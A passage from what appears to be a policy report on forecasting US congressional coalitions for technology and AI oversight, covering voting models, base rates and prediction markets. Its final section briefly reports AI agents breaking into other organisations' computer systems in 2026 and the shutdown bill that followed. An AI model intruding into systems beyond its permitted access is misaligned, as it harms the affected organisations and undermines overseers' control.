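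Trump postponed the deadline five times. On 22 January 2026 ByteDance and a group of investors closed a $14 billion deal that put the American app into a joint venture. *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version*, in The Week, gives ByteDance's remaining stake as 19.9 per cent, just under the law's limit of 20. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi hold 15 per cent each. A forecast that the law would force a sale would have come true a year late, and a forecast of a lasting ban from January 2025 would have been wrong. Some legislators still had doubts. In July, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) reported plans for a September hearing where members could ask about Chinese involvement.

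### The 2018 exception and the Kids Online Safety Act

Concern for children has united Republicans and Democrats for longer than any other complaint about the platforms. It led Congress to make its one major exception to Section 230. Backpage, a classified advertising site, had carried advertisements for sex with trafficked children, and courts had dismissed victims' lawsuits under Section 230. In January 2017 a Senate investigation found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime.

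Congress responded with a law, known as FOSTA-SESTA, that let states prosecute websites and victims sue them over sex trafficking. The House passed it 388–25 and the Senate 97–2, with Wyden and Paul against, and Trump signed it in April 2018. Large technology companies resisted at first, but their main trade group endorsed the Senate bill after sponsors narrowed it. The law did less than its supporters had hoped. The FBI had seized Backpage under older laws days before the signing, and the Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that prosecutors had used the main new criminal offence only once.

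The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) aimed at far more companies. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it in 2022. Its central provision, a duty of care, requires platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors, including eating disorders, anxiety and depression, when designing features such as endless scrolling. In July 2024 the Senate passed it 91–3, in a package with a children's privacy bill. Wyden, Paul and Mike Lee voted no.

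The House never voted on that bill. Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders said that the duty of care and new powers for the FTC could lead to censorship. A Republican aide told Axios (2024) that KOSA would pass if leaders allowed a vote, while the leaders said it lacked support. Only a roll call could settle that dispute. In December, Musk's company X helped revise the text and Musk, an ally of the incoming president, urged the House to pass it, but Johnson still did not allow a vote.

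The old disagreement over Section 230 had returned in a new form. Critics on the left feared that officials would treat material about being gay as harmful to children, and Republican leaders feared that a Democratic FTC would suppress conservative views. Both fears depended on who would decide what counted as reasonable. John Perrino of the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, told The Record that the answer could change from one administration to the next (*Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*).

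### Federal and state law in late 2026

The two chambers have since moved closer without agreeing. On 5 March 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own package, the KIDS Act, on a party-line vote. It contained a weaker version of KOSA with no duty of care and would have displaced state laws on the same subjects. In June the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, rewrote the package. They made the federal standard a minimum that states could exceed, added privacy rules for minors, and made platforms responsible for users they should know are children. Bernard (2026), in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, notes that the text also rules out any change to Section 230.

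The House passed the new version 267–117 on 29 June, 11 votes more than the two-thirds it needed under the fast procedure. According to Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, Democrats split 104–85 and Republicans 162–32. The rewrite had turned a partisan bill into a cross-party one, but 45 per cent of voting Democrats still opposed it.

The opponents had little in common. Massie called the package a danger to privacy. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told Politico, in *Kids' safety package wins House approval* (2026), that a warning from New York's attorney general and 44 others had weighed heavily on her. The attorneys general had written in May, before the rewrite, that the bill could limit the states' power to protect children. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, voted for the bill and called it "a good first step".

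In the Senate, Blackburn's stronger bill had 76 co-sponsors by June, and the Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August. Shortly before the pre-election recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, but Paul objected, and one objection is enough to block such a request. The bill's 76 supporters had the votes to end debate despite Paul, but Thune would have had to give up scarce floor time for a bill that House leaders opposed. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported in October that members of both chambers regarded the duty of care as a red line. It also reported that a House committee had reduced a proposed ban on social media for under-16s to a rule about parental consent for the use of their data.

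States have acted sooner, with mixed results in court. Sieff, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress*, describe five years of "largely failed" state regulation. Their law firm has represented the technology industry in these cases, but judges have indeed blocked many of the laws on free-speech grounds. Age checks for pornographic sites are an exception, since the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in 2025.

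State attorneys general have had more success with lawsuits. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay states up to $18 billion, verify users' ages and limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, according to Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026). Fifty-two attorneys general signed, including some from outside the 50 states. Their coalition was broader than any that either chamber of Congress has turned into law, and they could act without the Speaker's approval. But the settlement binds only Meta, expires after ten years and contains no duty of care. Erin Houchin, a Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Democrat, argued that it made a law for the whole industry more necessary.

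### Why some bills passed

Another successful bill, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House passed it 409–2. Melania Trump had campaigned for it, and President Trump signed it.

| Measure | What it covered | Main obstacle | Result |
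|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-trafficking exception, 2018 | One kind of crime | Industry, until sponsors narrowed the Senate bill | Law |
| TikTok divestment, 2024 | Chiefly one foreign-owned company | Senate delay, which the aid package overcame | Law |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | One kind of image | None with power to stop it | Law |
| Section 230 repeal, 2020 | Nearly every site with user posts | Most of Congress | Failed |
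| KOSA, 2024 | Design of most platforms that minors use | House Republican leaders | Passed Senate only |
| KIDS Act, 2026 | KOSA, children's privacy and about a dozen smaller measures | Senators who want a duty of care | Passed House only |

Narrowness best distinguishes the bills that became law from those that failed. A narrow bill threatens fewer companies, and it lets legislators avoid the question of how much lawful speech a platform should remove. All three bills that became law targeted something members of both parties could condemn without settling that question.

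Identifiable victims were less decisive. The cases of trafficked children helped pass the 2018 law, but bereaved parents have campaigned for KOSA for four years without getting it enacted. Maurine Molak, whose 16-year-old son killed himself after online bullying, has flown from Texas to Washington more than 20 times. Parents like her played a large part in the talks that removed the House bill's ceiling on state laws. Victims seem to help a bill win attention, votes and concessions, but they do not necessarily overcome a leader's objection to its main provision.

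TikTok's foreign ownership let its opponents argue for the bill on national security grounds, and probably made it easier for Republicans to vote to regulate a company. The bill was also narrow, and with only one such case, nobody can tell how much each factor mattered. Attaching the bill to a must-pass aid package also helped, because it spared the Senate a separate debate. But Trump could not get repeal of Section 230 into the 2020 defence bill, even by vetoing it. Must-pass bills include the measures that congressional leaders are willing to add, so a measure's inclusion is partly a sign of their support.

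A determined gatekeeper explains KOSA's failure in 2024 better than any count of supporters. That explanation is harder to use in a forecast, because it is easy to call someone a determined gatekeeper after a bill has died. But Johnson had stated his objections before that Congress ended, so a forecaster could have given them more weight than the 91 votes. Six prominent cases are also too few to estimate how much each feature adds to a bill's chances.

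For AI, the pattern favours child-safety rules for chatbots rather than oversight of frontier developers. The KIDS Act would require chatbots to tell minors that they are not human and give them crisis hotline details. An incident reporting rule for frontier developers would be just as narrow, but it has no supporters comparable to the parents who fly to Washington to lobby for child safety.

Combining children's online safety with AI preemption could lose votes for both. In June the White House was negotiating with Blackburn to support KOSA in exchange for preempting some state AI laws, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). Child-safety groups were uneasy about preemption, and White House officials disagreed about how far it should go. A senator who had co-sponsored KOSA would therefore have had a new reason to vote against it.

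## Methods for forecasting coalitions, and what the past record implies

Observers were wrong about the votes on facial recognition, privacy and social media mainly because they misjudged how legislators would vote or overlooked a gatekeeper. Spatial models address the first problem by estimating each legislator's position, and models of bill passage address the second by estimating whether a bill will become law. Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets collect human judgements about either question. A base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred, gives any of these methods a starting point.

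### Spatial models of voting

A spatial model starts from a table with one row for each legislator and one column for each recorded vote. A computer places members who usually vote together close to one another on a scale, and members who seldom do far apart. The result is an ideal point for each legislator, a number that summarises their past votes. The chance that a legislator votes yes on a bill is then

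P(yes) = logistic(a·θ − b)

Here θ is the legislator's ideal point, usually negative for liberals and positive for conservatives. The size of a measures how sharply the bill divides the two ends of the scale, and its sign shows which end supports the bill. The number b measures how hard the bill is to support, so a larger b lowers every legislator's chance of voting yes. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability. It turns 0 into 50 per cent, 3 into about 95 per cent and −3 into about 5 per cent.

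The formula follows from a simple model of how legislators choose. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gives each bill two positions on the scale, ζ for the policy if it passes and ψ for the policy if it fails. A legislator prefers whichever is closer, measured by squared distance, apart from random influences of typical size σ. Subtracting one squared distance from the other cancels θ² and leaves 2(ζ − ψ)θ − (ζ² − ψ²). Dividing by σ gives a = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ and b = (ζ² − ψ²)/σ. A bill that barely changes policy has a small a, so votes on it reveal little about anyone's position. Seo and colleagues use the normal curve instead of the logistic one, which makes little practical difference.

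Poole and Rosenthal (1990), in *Patterns of Congressional Voting*, applied a closely related model to congressional votes from 1789 to 1985. One dimension accounted for about 80 per cent of individual decisions, and a second added about 3 percentage points. Guessing that every House member voted with the winning side would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, so the model's advantage was smaller than the 80 per cent suggests. The model's figures also measure how well it fits the votes used to estimate it, and fitting those votes is easier than predicting new ones.

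Poole and Rosenthal's closest test of prediction was the Senate's 1987 rejection of Supreme Court nominee Robert Bork. Using senators' positions from 1985 and the announcements of a few committee members, their model predicted a 59–41 defeat. The actual vote was 58–42, and the model was right about 93 of the 100 senators. But it required the early announcements to locate the dividing line. They acknowledge that the model cannot predict how a new issue will map onto the scale, which is the main difficulty with frontier AI.

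They also found that legislators' positions had hardly moved since the Second World War, and that Congress changed mostly when new members replaced old ones. The surveillance votes are an exception, because many members changed sides when the presidency changed hands. A forecaster using fixed ideal points would therefore have to adjust a and b each time.

The formula also cannot represent a bill that the middle supports and both ends oppose, because it lets the chance of a yes vote only rise or only fall from left to right. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) calls this voting pattern "ends against the middle" behaviour. In 2021, for example, six progressive House Democrats who considered an infrastructure bill inadequate joined conservative Republicans in voting against it. Because of similar protest votes, a standard model rated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez more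 conservative than 69 per cent of House Democrats in the 2019–20 Congress. An AI audit bill could produce the same pattern if supporters of a pause and opponents of all regulation both rejected it.

Seo and colleagues correct for protest votes by adding a term that is zero unless a vote is far out of line with the member's record. Their correction places Ocasio-Cortez among the progressives, but it identifies a protest only after it has happened.

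### A vote on preemption with three blocs

Suppose a chamber has 45 Democrats, 35 business-minded Republicans and 20 populist Republicans. The two Republican blocs have always voted together against the Democrats, so a one-dimensional model puts every Republican at +1 and every Democrat at −1. A Republican then proposes a ban on state AI laws. A forecaster who assumes another party-line vote sets a = 3 and b = 0, which gives each Republican a 95 per cent chance of voting yes. The expected total is about 55 yes votes, enough to pass the ban.

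But the populists distrust AI companies and want their states to stay free to regulate them. If they join the Democrats, the ban gets only 35 votes and fails. A second dimension for trust in the industry can represent this split. The product a·θ then becomes a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂, where θ₁ is the party dimension and θ₂ is trust in the industry. The table uses a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3 and b = 3.

| Bloc | Members | θ₁ | θ₂ | Chance of yes, one dimension | Chance of yes, two dimensions |
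|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 45 | −1 | 0 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Business-minded Republicans | 35 | +1 | +1 | 95% | 95% |
| Populist Republicans | 20 | +1 | −1 | 95% | 5% |
| Expected yes votes | | | | 55 | 34 |

The second dimension corrects the forecast, but only because the example supplies numbers that a real forecaster would have to estimate. Party-line votes can't be used to estimate θ₂, because the two Republican blocs voted identically in all of them. The forecaster would need votes or statements that had already divided Republicans. Before the vote, they would also have to judge that this bill was about trust in the industry as well as party.

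The blocs are loosely based on Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 18*, which places Josh Hawley among the populists and David Sacks and Vice President JD Vance among the Republicans who favour AI. Saunders also describes a split among Democrats over AI, which the example leaves out. He calls the framework behind the map a heuristic, not a statistical estimate.

Researchers disagree about how often a second dimension matters. Voteview's *The Collapse of the Voting Structure* (2017), a collection of posts from the project that publishes Poole and Rosenthal's scores, argues that the second dimension has "slowly evaporated" since the 1990s, when it still captured divisions within each party over abortion and guns. The posts add that a Republican split could bring it back. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* finds that most major bills and policy areas involve more than one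 dimension, and that pooling votes across a whole Congress hides this. Both can be right, because a model that predicts most votes well may still fail on the unusual ones. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) cites a bill from 2009–10 on which a standard model misclassified 31 of 408 votes, and proposes letting a legislator's position vary by issue.

Civil rights is the strongest precedent for a split of this kind. Poole and Rosenthal found that from the 1940s to about 1970, a second dimension greatly improved the fit on civil rights votes, which divided northern from southern Democrats. AI could divide Republicans similarly, but Congress has held too few votes on it to measure the split.

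Members' social media posts might help forecast coalitions before Congress votes on frontier AI oversight. *Toward A Digital Twin of U.S. Congress* (2026) describes language models built from each member's tweets and uses them to predict votes and estimate how likely a member is to cross party lines. But members can abandon a position they tweeted more easily than one they voted for.

Spatial models also have no information about bills that never reach a vote. They estimate how members would vote if leaders scheduled one, so even a perfect model of the House would not have predicted that the 2022 privacy bill would die without a vote. Because leaders tend to avoid votes that would split their own party, the voting record contains fewer cross-party coalitions than members' preferences would produce.

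Near-unanimous votes are also missing, because Poole and Rosenthal leave out any vote in which fewer than 2.5 per cent of members were on the losing side. Their rule would exclude the Senate's 99–1 vote on state AI laws, the chamber's best-known vote on preemption.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

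| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A House committee approves it | 80% | Happened | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The House passes it | 30% | Happened | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| It becomes law | 10% | Did not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is 0.54/3 = 0.18. A perfect score is zero, and answering 50 per cent every time would score 0.25. Most of this forecaster's penalty comes from underestimating the chance of passage in the House. If they had called passage there impossible, their average would have been 0.35, because squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily.

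Forecasters' scores are comparable only when they forecast the same questions. Anyone can get a good score on thousands of bills that are almost certain to fail, so forecasters should compare their scores with the score they would have got by forecasting the base rate every time.

### Predicting which bills pass

Nay (2016), in *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, tried to predict which of 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015 would become law. Only 2,513 did, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 96 per cent of the time but missed every law. Nay trained a model on earlier Congresses, tested it on the next one, and repeated this through seven Congresses. Some versions used the bill's wording, while others used its context, such as the sponsor's party and committee posts, the number of cosponsors and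 the month of introduction.

| Information used | Brier score, at introduction | Brier score, latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Past enactment rate only | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context only | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

At introduction, the text alone predicted no better than the past rate, and the best model reduced the score by about 17 per cent. The larger improvement with the latest version is less useful than it looks, because a revised text is itself a sign that a bill is moving. About 87 per cent of bills never changed after introduction because they made no further progress. Some bills also change completely. The Affordable Care Act began as a short bill on housing tax changes for service members, and nobody could have predicted the health law from that wording.

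State legislatures give similar results. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) tried to predict which bills would get action on the floor, the step that gatekeepers control. A model using only information about sponsors was 76 per cent accurate, and adding their committee positions improved accuracy. Adding the bill's text to all the other information improved it by only 1.3 per cent. A bill's sponsors and their committee positions are therefore more useful than its text for predicting floor action.

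In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested several language models on 99 AI bills from various governments, of which 38 had been adopted and 61 had failed. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the share of adopted bills that a method identifies correctly and the share of failed bills that it identifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.50.

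| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Considering only whether it is a US federal bill | 0.86 |
| Language model reading the bill | 0.80 |
| The same, with earlier events added | 0.89 |
| Several language-model agents in discussion | 0.96 |

The simplest rule beat the model that read the bill, because federal bills fail far more often than the others. But that rule cannot distinguish one federal bill from another, which a forecaster of Congress needs to do. The 0.96 figure is unreliable because the models in that test were trained after 64 per cent of the bills, so some outcomes may have been in their training data. *Large Language Models* (2024) includes a prompt telling a model to use only information available when a bill was introduced, but this may not prevent the model from using later information.

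Le and colleagues also had language models play governments and companies proposing coalitions. In a simulation of American limits on chip exports, none of the 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese participants. When the instructions asked for a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 did. In another test, a model playing one organisation took up a partner's proposed action 35.5 per cent of the time when given the partner's argument, and 40.5 per cent when the prompt only listed the action as an option. The coalitions therefore depended heavily on the instructions and the options listed. These models were much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which may predict better but will also have been trained on more past outcomes.

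Predicting individual votes may be easier than simulating alliances. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) asked language models to vote as particular members would. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports that study's weighted F1 score as 0.793 without example votes in the prompt. F1 combines how often a prediction is right with how many of the real cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. But the predictions covered only votes that took place, so this approach has the same blind spot as a spatial model.

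One way to combine the two kinds of model is to forecast each stage separately. 535.fyi, a small forecasting site, multiplies the chance that a bill gets a floor vote, the chance that it passes if voted on, and the chance that it then survives the other chamber and the president. In June 2026, the site gave one House-passed bill a 92 per cent chance of winning a Senate majority if the Senate voted on it and a 69 per cent chance of reaching 60 votes, but only a 12 per cent chance of becoming law.

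Forecasters could also use the number of cosponsors a bill has. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (2026) relates this number to a bill's success in Congresses from 1973 onwards and counts bills that never reached a vote as failures. Including those bills avoids the selection problem in voting records, but a long list of cosponsors may be a result of a bill's good prospects as well as a cause.

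### Expert judgement and tournaments

Experts can consider things that no dataset contains, such as a Speaker's private objections or a senator's plans to retire, but their forecasting record is disappointing. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. On average, these experts did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily were more accurate than those who explained events with one big theory.

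A forecasting tournament puts the same precisely worded questions to many people, lets them update their probabilities as news arrives, and scores them when the answers are known. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led a research team in a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. A short course on probability and working in teams each made forecasters more accurate. The researchers called the most accurate 2 per cent of their forecasters superforecasters. This group mostly stayed ahead in later years, so their success was not just luck. Combining many forecasts, with more weight on people who had done well before, improved accuracy further.

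Most of those questions were resolved within about a year, so the results are weaker evidence about forecasts for 2028 than about forecasts for next summer. Forecasters also need past cases to learn from, and there are none for a vote on blocking an AI model. Asking several groups about the same measure would at least show how much informed people disagree.

Ambiguous wording also makes forecasting harder. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether the federal government would enact a law substantively regulating AI before January 2026. Executive orders, research funding and general technology laws did not count. A law like the Take It Down Act is hard to classify under those rules, because it covers both real and AI-generated intimate images. RAND's team would judge whether such a law fitted the spirit of the question, so forecasters also had to predict the team's judgement.

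### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if a bill becomes law and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 12 cents implies a chance of roughly 12 per cent. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying, which should push the price towards a better estimate.

Prediction markets have a good record on elections. Joyce Berg and colleagues (2008) compared a small academic market with 964 polls over five American presidential elections and found the market closer to the result 74 per cent of the time. But a committee vote on AI may lack an election's fixed date and large number of traders. Forecasting tournaments can do at least as well as markets. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) gave the same questions to both and found that statistically combined forecasts from individuals were more accurate than market prices.

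Low prices in a prediction market can be misleading when traders must wait a long time to be paid. Suppose a bill has almost no chance of passing within a year, but a contract that pays a dollar if it passes costs 3 cents. A trader who bets against the bill pays 97 cents to receive a dollar a year later, a return of about 3 per cent. A savings account may pay more, so few people will bother to correct the price. Such a market is therefore poor at distinguishing a 1 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one.

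A price also applies only to the exact wording of the contract. Octagon AI, which sells analysis of these markets, listed a price of 11 per cent for a two-year renewal of Section 702, the lapsed surveillance law. The chance of any renewal could be higher, because Congress could choose a different period. Forecasts of an AI coalition would have the same problem, since the price of a contract on a bill's passage does not indicate which legislators will support it.

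### A base rate from the three histories

A base rate requires a rule, set before counting, for which cases to include. This report counts a specific federal measure to restrict a technology or its use if, in one Congress, it had sponsors from both parties or votes from at least a fifth of each party's voting members. A measure that returned in a later Congress counts again. The table applies this rule to the histories in the last three sections and adds the votes needed to complete them.

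| Measure | Congress | Recorded support | Law in the same Congress? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of bulk phone records | 2013–14 | Amendment lost 205–217, but a 2014 bill passed the House | No |
| Limits on Section 702 searches | 2013–14 | House, 293–123 | No |
| Limits on Section 702 searches | 2015–16 | House, 255–174 | No |
| End of bulk phone records | 2015–16 | House, 338–88 | Yes |
| Sex-trafficking exception to Section 230 | 2017–18 | House, 388–25 | Yes |
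| Section 702 rewrite | 2017–18 | House, 183–233 | No |
| Facial recognition warrants | 2019–20 | One sponsor from each party | No |
| Consumer privacy (ADPPA) | 2021–22 | House committee, 53–2 | No |
| Kids Online Safety Act | 2021–22 | Sponsors from both parties | No |
| Consumer privacy (APRA) | 2023–24 | Lead authors from both parties | No |
| Section 702 warrants | 2023–24 | House, 212–212 | No |
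| Kids Online Safety Act | 2023–24 | Senate, 91–3 | No |
| TikTok divestment | 2023–24 | House, 352–65 | Yes |
| Take It Down Act | 2023–24 | Sponsors from both parties, and Senate passage without a roll call | No |
| Take It Down Act | 2025–26 | House, 409–2 | Yes |

Four of the 15 attempts (27 per cent) became law in the same Congress. Laplace's rule adds one success and one failure to the record, giving (4 + 1)/(15 + 2), or 29 per cent. The adjustment matters most when there are few cases, and it prevents a forecaster who has seen no successes from estimating the chance of success at zero.

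The rule assumes that every possible success rate is equally likely before the attempts are counted. On that assumption, and if the 15 attempts were independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that the underlying rate is between 13 and 48 per cent. Different criteria for including attempts give different results.

| Cases counted | Became law | Laplace estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 attempts | 4 of 15 | 29% | 13–48% |
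| Adding two calls for action that had only public statements from both parties | 4 of 17 | 26% | 12–44% |
| Only measures that passed at least one chamber | 4 of 9 | 45% | 22–70% |
| Only measures that restrict companies | 3 of 8 | 40% | 17–66% |
| Only broad rules for a whole industry | 0 of 4 | 17% | 1–45% |
| Each idea once, with success in any Congress so far | 4 of 8 | 50% | 25–75% |

The two added calls are the facial recognition moratorium of 2019 and the repeal of Section 230 in 2020. The four broad rules are the two privacy bills and the two attempts at the Kids Online Safety Act. The last row measures something different from the others because it gives ideas more than one Congress to succeed.

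Which row applies to a frontier AI bill depends on what the bill contains. An incident reporting duty for a handful of developers is about as narrow as the measures that succeeded. A national audit system that also displaces state law is more like the privacy bills, where disputes over preemption broke up the coalition. A forecaster could reasonably start at 40 per cent for the first and 17 per cent for the second, but the ranges overlap so much that the difference is only suggestive.

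### Which past cases are comparable

Fifteen attempts is a very small sample, and they are not independent because several involved the same people and the same dispute. The ranges therefore understate the true uncertainty. The table also slightly overstates the success rate, because it includes the current Congress's one success but none of its pending bills. If the children's online safety legislation and Massie's licence-plate camera bill both lapse in January, the count becomes 4 of 17 and the estimate falls to 26 per cent.

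A more serious objection is that these cases are in the table because they were prominent enough to write about. Members introduce many bills with a sponsor from each party, and most fail unnoticed. Le and colleagues searched 82,967 federal bills from the last six Congresses, including the current one, and found 558 with titles about AI, of which 14 (2.5 per cent) had become law. The forecast for a bill with one sponsor from each party and no other sign of progress should start much closer to 2.5 per cent than to 29 per cent.

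The 2.5 per cent is somewhat too low for forecasting policy, because official records list a bill as unsuccessful even if Congress adopts its text as part of another bill, which is how the TikTok divestment bill became law. It may also be too high for forecasting restrictions, because some of the 14 laws may not restrict anything. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted law, the Take It Down Act.

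Less famous cases might move the estimate either way. In 2020 a Senate amendment requiring warrants for people's browsing history fell one vote short of the 60 it needed. In 2022 Congress banned TikTok from federal devices. Adding this failure and this success gives 5 of 17 and an estimate of 32 per cent, so including them makes little difference. A systematic search would be more convincing than a few additions, because it would include forgotten bills.

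The widest disagreement is about whether consumer technology is the right comparison. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in having few operators, military uses and the potential for catastrophe. Congress put atomic energy under a federal commission in 1946. In 1926 it had given the government power to license pilots and aircraft, with support from an aviation industry that wanted the public to feel safe. Adding both laws to the 15 attempts would raise the estimate to 37 per cent.

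But these examples come to mind because Congress acted. In the 1970s many scientists feared that genetic engineering could create dangerous organisms, and members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate it. None became law, and researchers continued under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health. Any list of dangerous technologies chosen without regard to whether Congress passed a law would have to include genetic engineering.

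The circumstances differ too. The government already owned the atomic programme in 1946, so Congress did not have to take it from powerful private companies. Early aircraft crashed often and visibly, which drove customers away from airlines, whereas an AI company can gain customers while the public worries about its products. These differences make the consumer technology cases a better guide to the ordinary politics of 2027. The nuclear comparison would become more relevant if the government took a direct role in building frontier models, or if legislators came to see them mainly as weapons.

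### Net neutrality, where party was enough

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all traffic equally, so a provider cannot slow down one video service to favour another. The issue is not in the base-rate table because support for the rules came almost entirely from one party. In 2006 the issue still divided House Democrats, 58 of whom helped defeat an amendment to write the principle into law. When the House voted to restore the rules in 2019, every Democrat who voted supported the move, but only one Republican did.

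The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose majority normally comes from the president's party, was just as predictable. It adopted net neutrality rules in 2010, strengthened them in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. All four votes were 3–2, with Democrats for the rules and Republicans against. Someone who knew only which party controlled the commission could have predicted each vote, as could a one-dimensional spatial model.

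Net neutrality policy kept changing even though the coalitions around it were stable. The rules changed with the presidency, and courts struck them down in 2014 and again in January 2025. A forecaster could have predicted every FCC commissioner's vote and still been wrong about whether the rules would survive. If AI oversight becomes a similarly partisan issue, it will be easier to forecast who supports it, but any rules that depend on an agency's majority may last only until the other party wins the White House.

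Agreement among voters did not prevent the split. In a University of Maryland survey from December 2017, about three-quarters of Republican voters opposed repealing the rules, but all three Republican commissioners voted for repeal that week. The commission's party-line votes in 2010 and 2015 were a better guide than the survey. For AI, counting the legislators who break with their party on successive votes would give better warning of a similar split than polls showing that both parties' voters want guardrails.

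## Incidents: when a scare changes who supports oversight

Votes and party control change slowly, but a disaster can move legislators within days. Political scientists call a sudden, visible harm or scare a focusing event, because it draws attention to a problem and to existing proposals. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computer systems. A researcher then left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Congress reacted loudly, but few members changed sides.

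### How a focusing event works

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asks why governments take up some problems and ignore others. He separates the problems people worry about, the proposals specialists have drafted, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. These usually develop independently. When they come together, they open what Kingdon calls a policy window, a short period when major change is possible. A disaster can open the window, but nobody can write a good law in a few days, so people who already have a draft have the advantage. The window closes when officials act, fail to agree, or turn to something else.

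Thomas Birkland tested the idea of focusing events on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His book *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that either does harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The public and policymakers also learn of it at about the same time, so officials and companies have little chance to prepare their own account first.

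The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 did highly visible damage and ended a 14-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 had less concrete results. Birkland notes that its effects were intangible and that nuclear power already divided politicians sharply. Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, covers all American states over 25 years. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills. The number of new laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 75 per cent where Republicans controlled the legislature, while the researchers found no significant effect on the laws enacted where Democrats did. Shootings therefore drew legislators' attention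 to guns, but the effect on new laws depended on which party was in charge. AI divides the parties much less than guns do, so this party difference may be weaker, but an incident involving a rogue AI agent could still lead some legislators to demand faster American development instead of more oversight.

A measure can gain new supporters after an incident. In June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, 15 Republican senators voted for a gun safety law. The bill was also modest, which may explain some of that support. A broader proposal on background checks had won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed after the Newtown school shooting of 2012.

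An incident may prompt existing supporters to act sooner, or it may strengthen opponents, instead of winning new supporters. The House had twice voted to limit searches of Americans' communications, but rejected the same limits days after the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting. Journalists who report "momentum" rarely distinguish between these effects, although only new supporters add votes.

### From the July disclosure to the September alarm

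OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. Within days, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their models at short notice, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July that the bill would also let the government order a shutdown.

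The wider alarm came almost seven weeks later. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Current Anthropic employees publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included statements from lawmakers who seldom engage forcefully on the subject.

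The immediate trigger was therefore a warning, not a new harm. Coxon's warning may have had more effect than earlier ones because the July incident made him easier to believe. But his former colleagues' support could also explain the difference, and the approaching midterm elections gave politicians another reason to speak.

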